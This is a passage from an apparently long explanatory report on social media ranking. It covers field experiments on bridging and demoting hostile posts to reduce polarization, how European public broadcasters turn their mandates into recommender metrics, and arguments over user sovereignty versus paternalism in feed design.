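| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 |

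Only two rankings significantly reduced polarization on their own. Add News, which had the largest estimate, is an editorial intervention. Its designers chose outlets that the rating organisations NewsGuard and Ad Fontes both considered reliable. They drew a quarter of the posts from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones. They then matched posts to topics each person already saw, but did not ask whether Democrats and Republicans both approved of the result.

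People who got the extra news also reported the worst experiences, and they did no better than the control group at telling real headlines from altered ones. The quiz had only five headlines per survey, so it could easily have missed a small gain. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a blog post about the results, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers suggest that news about the other side may be "a downer". They also concede they had not really tested the rankings on users beforehand, so a more polished version might be less unpleasant.

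Diverse Approval had no significant effect on polarization, but this doesn't show that bridging fails. The estimate is uncertain, and the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 0.046 SD, as large as the best of the other rankings, to an increase of about 0.024 SD. The model may also have been wrong about what Republicans and Democrats would like, in which case participants never saw a feed with diverse approval. People spent less time on X with this ranking, which is some reason to doubt that the replacements were as engaging as the model predicted.

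The experiment is too small to rank the five. Of the two Uprank versions, only the one that demoted toxic posts had a significant effect. This suggests that demoting them helps, but the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

### Demoting hostile posts on X

A shorter experiment gives better evidence that hostile posts themselves affect how people feel about the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) also used a browser extension, but only on X and for ten days in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

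After three days without changes, the researchers ran two experiments in parallel, which 1,256 people completed in total. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, it inserted more of them, which raised exposure by 23%. After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree thermometer, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Merely using an extension would not easily explain effects of similar size in opposite directions. Both estimates are imprecise, however, and the first could plausibly be as low as 0.15 degrees or as high as 4.06.

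Participants reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points more when they saw more of them. By the final survey, Piccardi and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on emotions. They also found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. Most participants noticed nothing unusual, and anyone who scrolled far enough could still find the demoted posts. "We didn't remove anything," co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University, citing concerns about censorship.

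This approach requires less guesswork than Diverse Approval, because the model only has to recognise hostility in a text, not predict who would enjoy reading it. But it relies on the researchers' list of eight features instead of the two camps' judgment.

### A small experiment with actual votes

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024, published again at a larger conference in 2026), Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen collected votes from both sides first, so they didn't need predictions. About 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts arguing for or against six claims. Three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts about outcomes that would soon be known, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

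Another 995 people then rated how strongly they believed each claim, read three posts about it, and rated their belief again. One group saw the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes, the experiment's version of bridging. Another saw the posts their own side had upvoted most, as a personalised engagement feed might show. A third saw posts chosen at random.

To measure consensus, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition and checked how much their opinions had converged. Averaged over the three matters of opinion, bridging produced more consensus than the personalised engagement feed in 65% of comparisons, but random posts also beat bridging in 65% of comparisons. On this evidence, the benefit came from avoiding the personalised feed, not from choosing posts by balance.

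The definition may be partly to blame, because it favors posts with evenly split approval over posts with wide approval. A post with 60 upvotes from each side would outrank one with 200 from liberals and 150 from conservatives, even though far more people on both sides liked the second. Results also differed greatly from one claim to another, and there were only three matters of opinion, so a different choice of topics might have reversed the results.

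In the clearest result, people shown the personalised engagement feed rated its posts the most insightful and upvoted them most, but reached less consensus and made less accurate forecasts than people in any other condition. Choosing a feed by how informative users found it would therefore have meant choosing the one that informed them worst.

### Quieter extremists on Bluesky

William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues built three feeds on Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to use one of them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

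According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage than the chronological one before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Users of the engagement feed came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party. The redesigned feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and its users judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts. After the election, they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

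However, according to a summary of the paper *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the redesigned feed did not significantly change animosity. None of the feeds significantly changed how people posted, liked or shared. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% accounted for 75% of such engagement. A platform could therefore demote these posts without disappointing most of its users, at least on Bluesky, where users lean left.

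### How much a 1.5-point change matters

Stray and colleagues point out that the gap on the thermometer has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so a change of 1.5 points would undo about two and a half years of growth. That sounds more impressive than 1.5 points out of 40, but it is the same change. The effect is also no bigger than the usual effect of ranking changes inside companies, which Cunningham and colleagues put at less than 0.05 SD.

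Single encounters, such as watching a video about a likeable opponent, have a larger effect at first than a change in ranking. Stray and colleagues cite a review that found an average reduction of 5.4 points, but such effects tend to fade. A platform can keep a ranking in place indefinitely and apply it to everyone. If the ranking's effect lasted, a small change across a whole country might be worth more than a large one among a few thousand volunteers.

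An effect this small could be due to chance, especially as the researchers examined ten main outcomes. Piccardi and colleagues' result makes that less likely, though the two numbers are not quite comparable. Their 2.11-degree change is in warmth towards the other party alone, while the 1.5-point change also includes cooler feelings towards one's own. The earlier experiments with chronological feeds found no significant effect on polarization, perhaps because those feeds reorder posts without regard to how hostile they are.

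Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the last survey in January 2025. Dropout rates were about the same for each ranking, so dropout probably did not create the difference between the groups, but it does limit whom the results describe. The sample leaned Democratic, and people willing to keep the extension for months may be unusually patient with a rearranged feed. Among participants who had not used X on their computers beforehand, the estimated fall in polarization was only 0.015 SD and not significant, so the effect may depend heavily on X.

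In other ways the experiment may understate what a platform could do. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones, where most people mainly use social media. Their friends and the accounts they followed kept the ordinary feed too. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects, because less polarized people share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would write posts to suit the new ranking.

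The effect on writers could also go the other way. If a ranking rewards compassion and personal stories, a campaigner can open an attack with a moving story about a victim. Some would do so sincerely and others to rank higher, and the two would be hard to distinguish with a classifier. Browser experiments can't settle this, because a few thousand people with an extension are too few for writers to change their posts.

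### Whether affective polarization is the right target

Like Ovadya and Thorburn, Stray and colleagues want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it. They chose affective polarization because other researchers link hostility between parties to intolerance, weaker support for democratic norms and sometimes violence. But they acknowledge scholars who find little evidence that such hostility leads people to support political violence or undemocratic behaviour. If those scholars are right, a platform could make its users like each other more without making democracy safer.

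The experiment doesn't show which view is right. Polarization fell and support for political violence did not, as the sceptics would predict. But a change of 0.027 standard deviations in one attitude would produce an even smaller change in anything it influences, and the surveys could not have detected that.

The index also counts warmer feelings towards the other party and cooler feelings towards one's own as equal progress. If someone rates their own party at 80 and the other at 40, the gap narrows by 1.5 points whether the other party's rating rises to 41.5 or their own party's falls to 78.5. In the pooled results, about half of the reduction came from cooler feelings towards people's own side, although neither half was significant separately. The thermometer score is the same whether a partisan has become more honest about their own party's faults, and so may be better informed, or has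 merely become disillusioned with politics, and may not be.

A feed that aims at agreement can do harm by bringing everyone to the same wrong answer. Burton and colleagues give the example of whether the sea will rise by more than 0.3 metres by 2100, which has a right answer. They suggest that on such questions it may be better to preserve varied opinions whose average is accurate. They also tested a ranking for this purpose, which showed people posts that the other side had upvoted and their own side had ignored. It improved the accuracy of forecasts more often than bridging did, but showing everyone the posts with the most total votes, up or down, did better still.

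The Bluesky experiment suggests a target that is easier to defend, which is giving users an accurate picture of what other people think. Whether most people find a toxic post acceptable is a factual question, and researchers can check users' guesses against what others say. Ruth could welcome a truer picture of her opponents without giving up her anger about evictions. A feed that corrected her picture might leave her just as hostile, as the redesigned feed apparently left its users. Whether that feed counted as a success would depend on whether the goal was accuracy or warmer relations between the parties.

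## Editorial judgment and the mandates of public broadcasters

Add News, one of the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, used professional assessments of news outlets instead of asking users or opposing camps what was worth seeing. Newspapers and broadcasters have always worked in roughly this way. Editorial judgment means that trained staff decide which stories matter, whether the evidence supports them, and how much prominence each deserves. Editors justify these decisions by professional norms such as accuracy and fairness, although they also watch their ratings.

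A public-interest mandate is a legal duty to serve purposes that the law lists, such as informing citizens. Editors at public service media choose stories under that duty, while commercial newspapers exercise editorial judgment without one. Under government control, ministers or people who answer to them decide what the audience sees. A broadcaster with an admirable mandate can still come under government control if ministers can dismiss an editor over a story they dislike.

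### Who enforces the duties of the BBC and ZDF

The UK government's *BBC Charter* requires the BBC to provide "impartial, high-quality and distinctive output and services which inform, educate and entertain". It also lists five public purposes, including supporting learning and helping people take part in democracy. A board of 14 is responsible for meeting these duties, and its members may not take instructions from ministers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversees the BBC. The board must comply with Ofcom's decisions even if it thinks they conflict with the Charter, though it can challenge them in court.

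These rules keep ministers away from individual programmes but leave them considerable influence over the institution. The monarch appoints the BBC's chair by Order in Council, on ministers' advice, after an open competition. The Charter expires at the end of 2027, and the BBC has to negotiate each renewal with a government that its journalists are supposed to scrutinise.

ZDF, one of Germany's national public broadcasters, gets its remit from a treaty between the country's 16 states. Grün (2023) summarises its principles as "objectivity and impartiality of reporting, diversity of opinion and the balance of offerings" in *Personalization@ZDF*, a presentation by a member of ZDF's staff. A television council with members from the states, the federal government, churches, unions and other groups supervises ZDF from within. In 2014 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and others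 close to the state may hold at most a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. Riemann (2025) explains in *A Compass to Navigate the Audience?* that the treaty also obliges public broadcasters to set quality standards and report every two years on how well their services meet them.

### How ZDF turns its remit into numbers

Neither the Charter nor the treaty tells a recommender system which programme to put first. ZDF staff acknowledged in *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* (2022) that there is no easy way to measure values directly, so they look for measurable substitutes. Grün lists four:

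- **Coverage** is how much of the catalogue the system recommends.
- **Novelty** is how often it recommends niche programmes.
- **Diversity** is how varied the recommended programmes are.
- **Serendipity** is how often it recommends something outside the viewer's known interests.

Suppose a broadcaster has 20 programmes and recommends four each to two viewers, Anna and Ben. Coverage is the number of different programmes recommended to either of them, divided by 20. A simple diversity score is the share of programme pairs in a list whose genres differ.

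Anna's list has two crime dramas, a football match and a documentary about rivers. Four programmes make six pairs. Only the two crime dramas match, so five of the six pairs differ and the score is 5/6, or 0.83. Ben's list has the same football match, the same two crime dramas and a third one. Three of his six pairs differ, so his score is 0.5. The two lists contain five different programmes between them, so coverage is 5/20, or 25%. The table compares this with two other ways of filling the lists.

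| Recommendations | Coverage | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's and Ben's lists as above | 25% | 0.67 |
| The same four programmes for both, each from a different genre | 20% | **1** |
| Four crime dramas for Anna, four football matches for Ben | **40%** | 0 |

The last feed makes the most use of the catalogue, but neither viewer sees any variety. The shared list gives both of them variety but leaves out 80% of what the broadcaster has made. A broadcaster has to decide which drawback is worse, and it can't do that just by consulting a treaty that mentions "diversity".

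The river documentary would count towards novelty if few people watch it, but towards serendipity only if Anna has shown no interest in nature before. None of the four measures assesses its accuracy. Public broadcasters can leave accuracy out because editors have already approved everything in the catalogue. A social media platform that copied these measures would lack this safeguard, so four hoaxes on four subjects would get a perfect diversity score.

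*What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) points out that commercial platforms also vary their lists, because people tire of seeing the same thing. Grün reports that adding some randomness, or forcing different programmes into a list, improved ZDF's ordinary business measures. ZDF also uses multi-armed bandits, algorithms that mostly show what has done well but keep trying other programmes. By 2023, automatic recommendations accounted for half of the viewing that started from the front page of its streaming service.

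ZDF built the ZDF-Compass to assess its programmes more broadly. Riemann interviewed seven managers involved in it. The Compass has four levels: how much people use ZDF's programmes, how good the programmes are, how they affect viewers, and whether the public accepts the broadcasting fee. ZDF measures quality largely by asking users, so its standard relies partly on stated preference. Viewers can say whether a report seemed credible, but they can't easily notice that it omitted the most important fact. Riemann also found that simple usage figures still dominate.

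### Editors inside the recommender at the BBC and VRT

Broadcasters disagree about whether to put public values into numbers. *Designing personalisation of European public service media (PSM)* (Fieiras-Ceide, Vaz-Álvarez and Túñez-López, 2023) draws on interviews with managers at 14 European broadcasters. The Dutch broadcaster NPO tries to express its values in a form that an algorithm can use. The BBC and Denmark's DR doubted that anyone could define public service precisely enough for an algorithm to apply it.

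The BBC therefore relies heavily on editors to judge what its recommenders produce. Before a new system goes live, editors assemble test items likely to cause trouble, such as stories with legal risks or distressing subjects. They then score the prototype's recommendations, and data scientists adjust it until the scores are high enough. The BBC launches the system only after it has performed well for several weeks in a row. In 2023, however, the BBC still judged live recommenders mainly by how often people clicked.

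Some editorial decisions become fixed instructions, which the BBC calls business rules. In *Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025), an editor says these rules can promote an item, block old ones, or hold back programmes about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders unless they are "very relevant and appropriate". If relevance meant only similarity to what someone had watched before, a test of relevance alone would send programmes about eating disorders mainly to the people they were most likely to affect, so somebody still has to judge when showing one is appropriate.

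Iordache and colleagues compared the BBC with VRT, the public broadcaster of Flanders, by interviewing 16 people at the two organisations in 2024. VRT's contract with the Flemish government requires it to build a recommender that broadens people's tastes. VRT measures breadth with a "taste score", based on how evenly a person's viewing is spread across six categories, most of them genres. Someone who watches only fiction scores 0, and someone who divides their viewing equally among all six scores 100. Unlike ZDF's measures, the taste score is based on what people watch rather than what the system recommends.

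The average score of people who had low scores when VRT relaunched its streaming service doubled between September and December 2022. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of them had probably just been watching one series and would have moved on anyway, and editors were also broadening the selection by hand. A high score also doesn't mean that someone has encountered opposing political views. A VRT director complained that the algorithm gives a football match the same value as a programme about how sport builds communities, and wanted staff to score the second kind higher.

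No law requires the BBC to broaden its audiences' tastes. Its chief product officer described a "trade-off between growth and breadth", in which the recommender first shows people things they like, then suggests a wider range once they see value in the service. The BBC can defend this approach by citing its duty to serve all audiences, which it can't fulfil if few people use the service, but the same argument could justify putting off breadth indefinitely.

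VRT also faces market pressure. One of its researchers said that a commercial company could simply give people more of the same, while VRT's duty to broaden tastes made it harder to build an algorithm that performs as well as Netflix's. At both broadcasters, editors still control much of the front page. VRT's streaming manager vowed never to hand it over entirely to algorithms, because they can't always identify which stories matter to society.

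### A simple method against a newer one at ARD

A test at ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster, suggests that a broadcaster can serve the public without losing viewers. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, randomly divided 109,318 users of ARD's streaming service among five sources of recommendations for two weeks. Three were personalised. The simplest recommended programmes that share an audience with those the user had already watched. The other two were matrix factorisation, the technique behind Community Notes, and a neural network that learns to fill in gaps in people's viewing histories. Of two smaller groups, one received picks from a list made by editors and the other received random programmes.

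| | Simple method | Matrix factorisation | Neural network | Editors' list | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations clicked | **3.87%** | 3.60% | 3.60% | 1.20% | 0.95% |
| Average share of a video played | **49.7%** | 45.3% | 44.7% | 32.7% | 36.8% |
| Coverage | 78.6% | 70.4% | 74.4% | 3.6% | **100%** |
| Diversity | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | **0.71** |
| Share from the most popular 2% of programmes | 79.4% | 80.8% | 84.2% | 98.0% | **44.5%** |

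Tests on past data had favoured the neural network. With real viewers, the simple method did better on engagement because people played more of each video, though the difference in clicks was not statistically significant. Of the three personalised methods, the simple one also had the highest coverage and relied least on popular programmes. It took 14 minutes to train, compared with nearly four hours for the neural network. But it scored lowest of all five methods on diversity, another public-value measure.

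The poor result for the editors' list is weak evidence about editors, because ARD kept the list unchanged for the whole two weeks. An editor would have replaced stale items every day. Hauck and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone learned anything, which a broadcaster with a duty to inform would presumably want to know.

### Why "diversity" has no single meaning

In *Diversity of What?* (2024), Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library. They also gave each person 15 items from a catalogue like their employer's and asked them to pick a diverse set of five, without defining "diverse".

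Nearly everyone tried to mix categories or topics, but they differed on almost everything else. Some chose five items that differed from one another, while others looked for items that each contained several perspectives, such as a political programme with guests from most of the major parties. One person at the library picked five books on LGBTQ life from different cultures and periods. Some wanted to represent political parties in proportion to their size, and others wanted to favour outsiders.

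The three organisations also had different goals. The broadcaster wanted viewers both to recognise themselves and to meet people unlike them, which can require opposite recommendations. The news organisation mostly sought diversity by covering several perspectives within each story, and didn't build it into the recommender. The library wanted more people to read, and its staff disagreed about whether to nudge people who only read comics towards more highbrow books. Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that a standard definition of diversity is unlikely, and that each organisation should work out and state its own.

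### One news day under four models of democracy

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what news is for. In 2019, Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam distinguished four models of democracy and asked what each would require of a news recommender. In the liberal model, people should be free to develop their own interests and opinions, and the news should serve their choices. In the participatory model, citizens need shared knowledge to take part, and the news should represent society as it is. In the deliberative model, citizens should weigh competing arguments, so the news should give those arguments equal room, preferably in a calm tone. In the critical model, the news should challenge those in power by amplifying people the public seldom hears.

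Suppose parliament is debating a bill to restrict evictions, and parties with 70% of the seats support it. A public broadcaster's app has ten comment pieces on the bill to show. Tom, one of its users, follows cycling and has never opened a story about housing.

| Model | What Tom sees first | How the ten comment pieces divide |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | The day's cycling race | Tom gets none unless he asks, while a landlord gets as many as she wants |
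| Participatory | An explainer on what the bill would change and how to contact his representative | Seven for the bill and three against |
| Deliberative | The best argument on each side, with replies | Five for and five against |
| Critical | An evicted family's account, however angry | Most come from tenants and homeless people whom no party represents well |

Each of these feeds is diverse in some sense, and ZDF's four measures give no basis for choosing between them. The liberal feed, for instance, varies from person to person, and the critical one includes voices missing elsewhere. A 7–3 split counts as fair in the participatory feed but as biased in the deliberative one.

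Ruth, who believes anger at injustice is a duty, would favour the critical feed, while a supporter of bridging would probably prefer the deliberative one. Public broadcasters can't adopt the critical model in full without straining their duty of impartiality. But Vrijenhoek and colleagues note Helberger's suggestion that they could partly fill this role, since commercial companies are less likely to.

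### Objections to letting editors decide

A broadcaster that tries to broaden people's tastes assumes those tastes are too narrow. Whether or not this paternalism is justified, it is mild in practice because viewers can easily leave. A director at the BBC worried that without personalisation, viewers would think the BBC was "trying too hard to push certain things to people". Staff at the Dutch broadcaster said the user should always make the final choice. Still, a mild nudge can have a large effect when most people click on whatever they are shown.

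Critics also suspect editors of imposing the taste of an educated elite. The staff who make these decisions are not representative of the public. Of the 12 people in the Dutch interviews, 11 were white and nine were men, a makeup that Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider typical of people who work on recommender systems in the Netherlands. The Austrian broadcaster ORF's *Medium für alle?* (2024) includes a chapter on challenging elite bias in public service media.

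Evidence from a large German public streaming service suggests the opposite. In *Let Me Entertain You*, de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues (2025) reconstructed editors' picks from archived copies of the service's 2022 pages. Entertainment made up 18% of the available videos, but 69% of the editors' picks and 47% of the algorithm's. Information made up 42% of the videos, but 6% of the editors' picks and 3% of the algorithm's. The contrast with the catalogue is somewhat exaggerated, because many of the information videos were short news clips that soon went out of date. By running time, entertainment made up 31% of the catalogue.

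Viewers evidently wanted cultural content, and these editors may have underestimated how much. When viewers used the search box, 18% of their clicks went to culture, more than twice its share of the editors' picks (8%) or the algorithm's (6%).

Political capture is a more serious danger, and an open-ended mandate would reduce it. *BBC Charter Review*, the website of the civil society coalition British Broadcasting Challenge, calls for a permanent BBC that is free of government influence. A government can also put pressure on a broadcaster through its budget, without interfering in its programmes. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required EU countries to fund public broadcasters predictably and appoint their heads through open and transparent procedures. The Act doesn't apply in Britain, where the government was still finalising its proposals for the next Charter in October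 2026. A House of Lords committee had urged it in September to fund any new duties, according to the UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026).

Public broadcasters also need the trust of people who disagree with one another, and that trust is uneven. In November 2025 the BBC's director-general and its head of news resigned after an outcry over a documentary that had spliced together separate parts of a speech by Donald Trump. Defenders can reply that people can judge such failures against the BBC's published standards, whereas X has no duty of impartiality. That is a real advantage, but it won't win over people who distrust established institutions in general. If Andreou and Sirivianos are right that such distrust divides raters on Community Notes independently of left-right politics, even a politically balanced broadcaster would look partisan to some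 of its audience.

Evidence that public broadcasters' recommendations leave people better informed would help, but the tests at ZDF, VRT and ARD measured viewing, variety and popularity instead. The closest experimental evidence is the headline quiz in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which Add News brought no detectable gain. However, a few news posts in a social media feed provide much less news than a nightly bulletin.

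Finally, a mandate achieves little if people are looking elsewhere. A committee of MPs believes the BBC faces "managed decline" without reform, as viewing habits change and fewer households pay the licence fee (UK Parliament, *BBC Royal Charter Review*, 2026). The BBC and YouTube each had 19% of video viewing in late 2025, according to government figures cited in a journalists' union newsletter (The Freelance, *Defend public service broadcasters*, 2026). Social media are the main way to get news for three-quarters of people aged 16 to 24, according to Ofcom figures reported by Mann (*UK plans trusted news source prominence*, 2026). The choices BBC editors make for the front page of its own app can therefore miss most of this age group.

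### Rules that make public-interest content prominent elsewhere

Some governments therefore want other companies to make public-interest content easy to find. Under Article 84 of Germany's state media treaty, the menus of smart TVs and similar devices must already make certain services particularly easy to find. Public broadcasters' services generally qualify under the treaty itself, according to a guide by the media authority LFK (2025). Private services have to apply to the state media authorities, which consider factors such as how much news and regional information each service provides. In June 2025 the authorities gave this status to 320 services, of which 247 were local, regional or limited to one state (Etteldorf, 2025, *Public value determination procedure for content discoverability on user interfaces completed*). The authorities are independent of the government, so ministers don't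 draw up the list.

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive allows, but does not require, member states to ensure "appropriate prominence" for audiovisual services of general interest. From May 2027, the European Media Freedom Act will give people a right to change the default settings that determine which services their devices show them. A country can thus put its public broadcaster at the top of the menu, though viewers will have the right to move it down. Neither law requires social media companies to promote public broadcasters' posts in their feeds.

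The UK may go further. Its Media Act 2024 provides for public broadcasters' apps to be prominent on smart TVs. In June 2026 the government published a consultation paper (Green Paper) with options for extending prominence to social media and video-sharing platforms. Mann reports that the rules could cover news from the BBC, ITV, STV, Channel 4, S4C and 5, as well as "other trustworthy providers", including local and national newspapers. The consultation closed on 31 August. In *'Platforms Will Push Back'*, from late September, Taylor (2026) still described government compulsion as a possibility, so platforms have no such duty yet.

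A feed is harder to regulate than a television menu, where an official can check whether the BBC's app is in the first row. Every user's feed is different, and it ranks posts rather than broadcasters. If the law required one of the first ten posts to come from an approved news provider, the platform would still choose which one. If it chose by predicted engagement, it could satisfy the law with a BBC clip about a celebrity's divorce instead of a BBC report on the city budget. A regulator could prevent this only by deciding which stories deserve the place, and ministers are kept out of the BBC's boardroom to protect editors from that kind of instruction.

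## When the standards conflict: who may overrule the user

Suppose five posts compete for the first place in Ruth's feed one evening:

- an attack on a minister who opposes a bill to restrict evictions
- a pottery video (Ruth has recently taken up pottery)
- a newspaper's investigation into illegal evictions
- a story about firefighters who rescued a family from a flood
- an explainer on what the bill would change

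The table gives each post an invented score from 0 to 10 under each of five standards. For bridging, people who sympathise with tenants and people who sympathise with landlords rate the post separately, and the lower rating is the score. Tenant sympathisers give the investigation 9 and landlord sympathisers give it 4, so it scores 4.

| Post | Engagement | Stated preference | Reflective preference | Bridging | Editor | Total |
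|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the minister | **9** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Pottery video | 5 | **9** | 4 | 6 | 2 | 26 |
| Investigation | 4 | 5 | **9** | 4 | 8 | **30** |
| Rescue story | 7 | 7 | 3 | **9** | 3 | 29 |
| Explainer on the bill | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | **9** | 27 |

Each standard puts a different post first. Ruth would probably watch the attack, but she asks the app for pottery. On reflection, she thinks she ought to know about the evictions. Both groups like the post about the firefighters, and the editor wants people to understand the bill before parliament votes on it.

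When the scores are added up, the winner depends on how much each one counts. Equal weights look like a fair compromise and put the investigation first. If engagement counts twice, the rescue story wins by 36 to 34. The pottery video wins if stated preference counts three times, the explainer if the editor counts five times, and the attack if engagement counts seven times. Whoever sets the weights can therefore put any of the five posts first, so the parties would still have to agree on the weights. The scales matter in the same way, since an editor who halved every score they gave would have half the influence.

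### The case for letting the user decide

User sovereignty is the view that nobody may overrule an adult's choice about what to see. It owes much to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859): "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Applied to a feed, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What people read and watch mainly affects themselves.
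2. Adults usually know their own interests better than anyone else does, and care about them more.
3. Even when someone else would choose better, choosing for oneself is part of running one's own life.
4. So nobody may overrule an adult's choice of feed.

The second premise is a claim about knowledge, and evidence could refute it in a particular case. The third would still protect Ruth if she chose badly. Neither premise supports a company that infers her wishes from her clicks, because the company has not let her choose.

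Mill made exceptions for children and for people who don't know what they are doing. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time for a warning, a passer-by may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the passer-by may only warn them. Ruth doesn't want to believe a faked photograph, so putting a note under it respects her choice better than hiding the photograph would.

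American law similarly protects listeners. Grimmelmann (2019), in *Listeners' Choices*, finds that free-speech doctrine consistently honours their choices, and that willing listeners win when their choices conflict with those of unwilling ones. *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* describes Lamont v. Postmaster General, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Post Office deliver "communist political propaganda" only to people who asked for it in writing. The Court thought that requirement too great a burden. But these rights restrain the government, not X or Meta, which remain free to overrule Ruth.

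Johnson and Kertai (2026) also support this argument in *Comments to Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security*, urging legislators to help users shape their own feeds rather than ban or discourage personalised recommendations.

### Overruling users for their own good

Even if a feed mainly affects its reader, one could object to leaving the choice to readers because they make mistakes. The philosopher Alvin Goldman coined the term "epistemic paternalism" for one way of responding to such mistakes. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* explains that it occurs when whoever controls a channel of communication substitutes their own judgment for the audience's to improve the audience's beliefs. Courts do this when they keep hearsay and a defendant's past crimes from jurors without asking them, and a platform does it when it quietly demotes false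 posts for the reader's sake.

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends such interference by arguing that people are prone to bias but overrate their own reasoning, so they can see why others should accept help but not why they should themselves. If this is right, an optional filter for misleading posts would mostly attract people who already read carefully.

The comparison with courts is weakened, however, by what the rules of evidence are for and how judges apply them. The rules exist largely to protect the defendant, who may go to prison if the jurors reach a false belief. Judges also apply published rules to a narrow question, and a higher court can correct them. A platform that demotes posts for Ruth's own good isn't protecting a third party from her mistakes, and in most cases no higher body can correct its decisions.

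Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, raises a different problem: evidence on one subject affects what people conclude about others. Suppose a platform hides even accurate reports of side effects because they frighten readers too much. A reader thinks a new heart drug has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Alarming reports would have a 90% chance of appearing if the drug were dangerous and a 10% chance if it were safe. Seeing no reports should therefore lower the reader's estimate to about 1.2%. But once the reader knows that the platform hides all such reports, their absence is no longer evidence of safety, and the estimate stays at 10%. A policy meant to calm people about one drug has left them more worried about the rest. Joshi concludes that a justified paternalist would need an exceptionally strong grasp of the evidence, which people rarely have.

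It is also unclear why better beliefs would justify interference. Bullock presents this as a dilemma in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*. If better beliefs matter because they improve someone's life, epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism, and its defenders must show that the person benefits. If better beliefs matter in themselves, it is hard to see why they would outweigh a person's freedom to inquire as they like. Hiding a false rumour about an actor's divorce would make Ruth's beliefs more accurate but would hardly improve her life.

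Paternalism is easiest to defend for children, whom Mill excluded from his argument against it. According to *What does Meta's US settlement on child safety mean for Europe?* (Jahangir, 2026), litigation in the United States has forced Meta to overhaul its safety settings for teenagers. Paternalism is much harder to defend for an adult like Ruth when the question isn't one of fact. To hide the attack on the minister for Ruth's own good, a platform would have to know that she is wrong to consider anger a duty.

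### When a choice affects other people

Seat belt laws mainly protect the person wearing the belt, while indoor smoking bans mainly protect everyone else in the room. A legislature can therefore ban indoor smoking without claiming to know what is good for smokers. A platform could similarly move the attack on the minister down Ruth's feed because of its effect on other people, while accepting that she enjoys it and would still want it after a year's thought. The first premise of user sovereignty leaves out that effect.

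One such effect is on shared knowledge. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2023), in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, points out that good information for some people is not enough if others in the same public are badly misled. Well-informed people have to live with decisions that everyone makes, and they will find it hard to cooperate with people they believe are deceived. Hostility and election results also affect people who never chose the feed.

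Each reader contributes almost nothing to these effects. Lazar uses two thought experiments to explain why such small contributions can still matter. In the first, a man is trapped in a tank that will fill with water if a switch flips. A thousand people each press a button that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping it, so the chance that the switch flips is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the second, each button adds one litre of water, and the man drowns once the tank holds more than 700 litres, so the thousand presses together kill him even though no single litre would.

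Online radicalisation resembles the first case, since a post that affects hardly anyone will probably affect somebody if enough people see it. A flood of likes on an insult resembles the second. Lazar argues that banning any one contributor would be disproportionate, but that the platform should limit how far such posts spread, because it combines the separate acts into a harm. The same reasoning applies to readers. Ruth does nothing wrong by watching the attack, and ranking such posts lower for everyone doesn't imply that she does.

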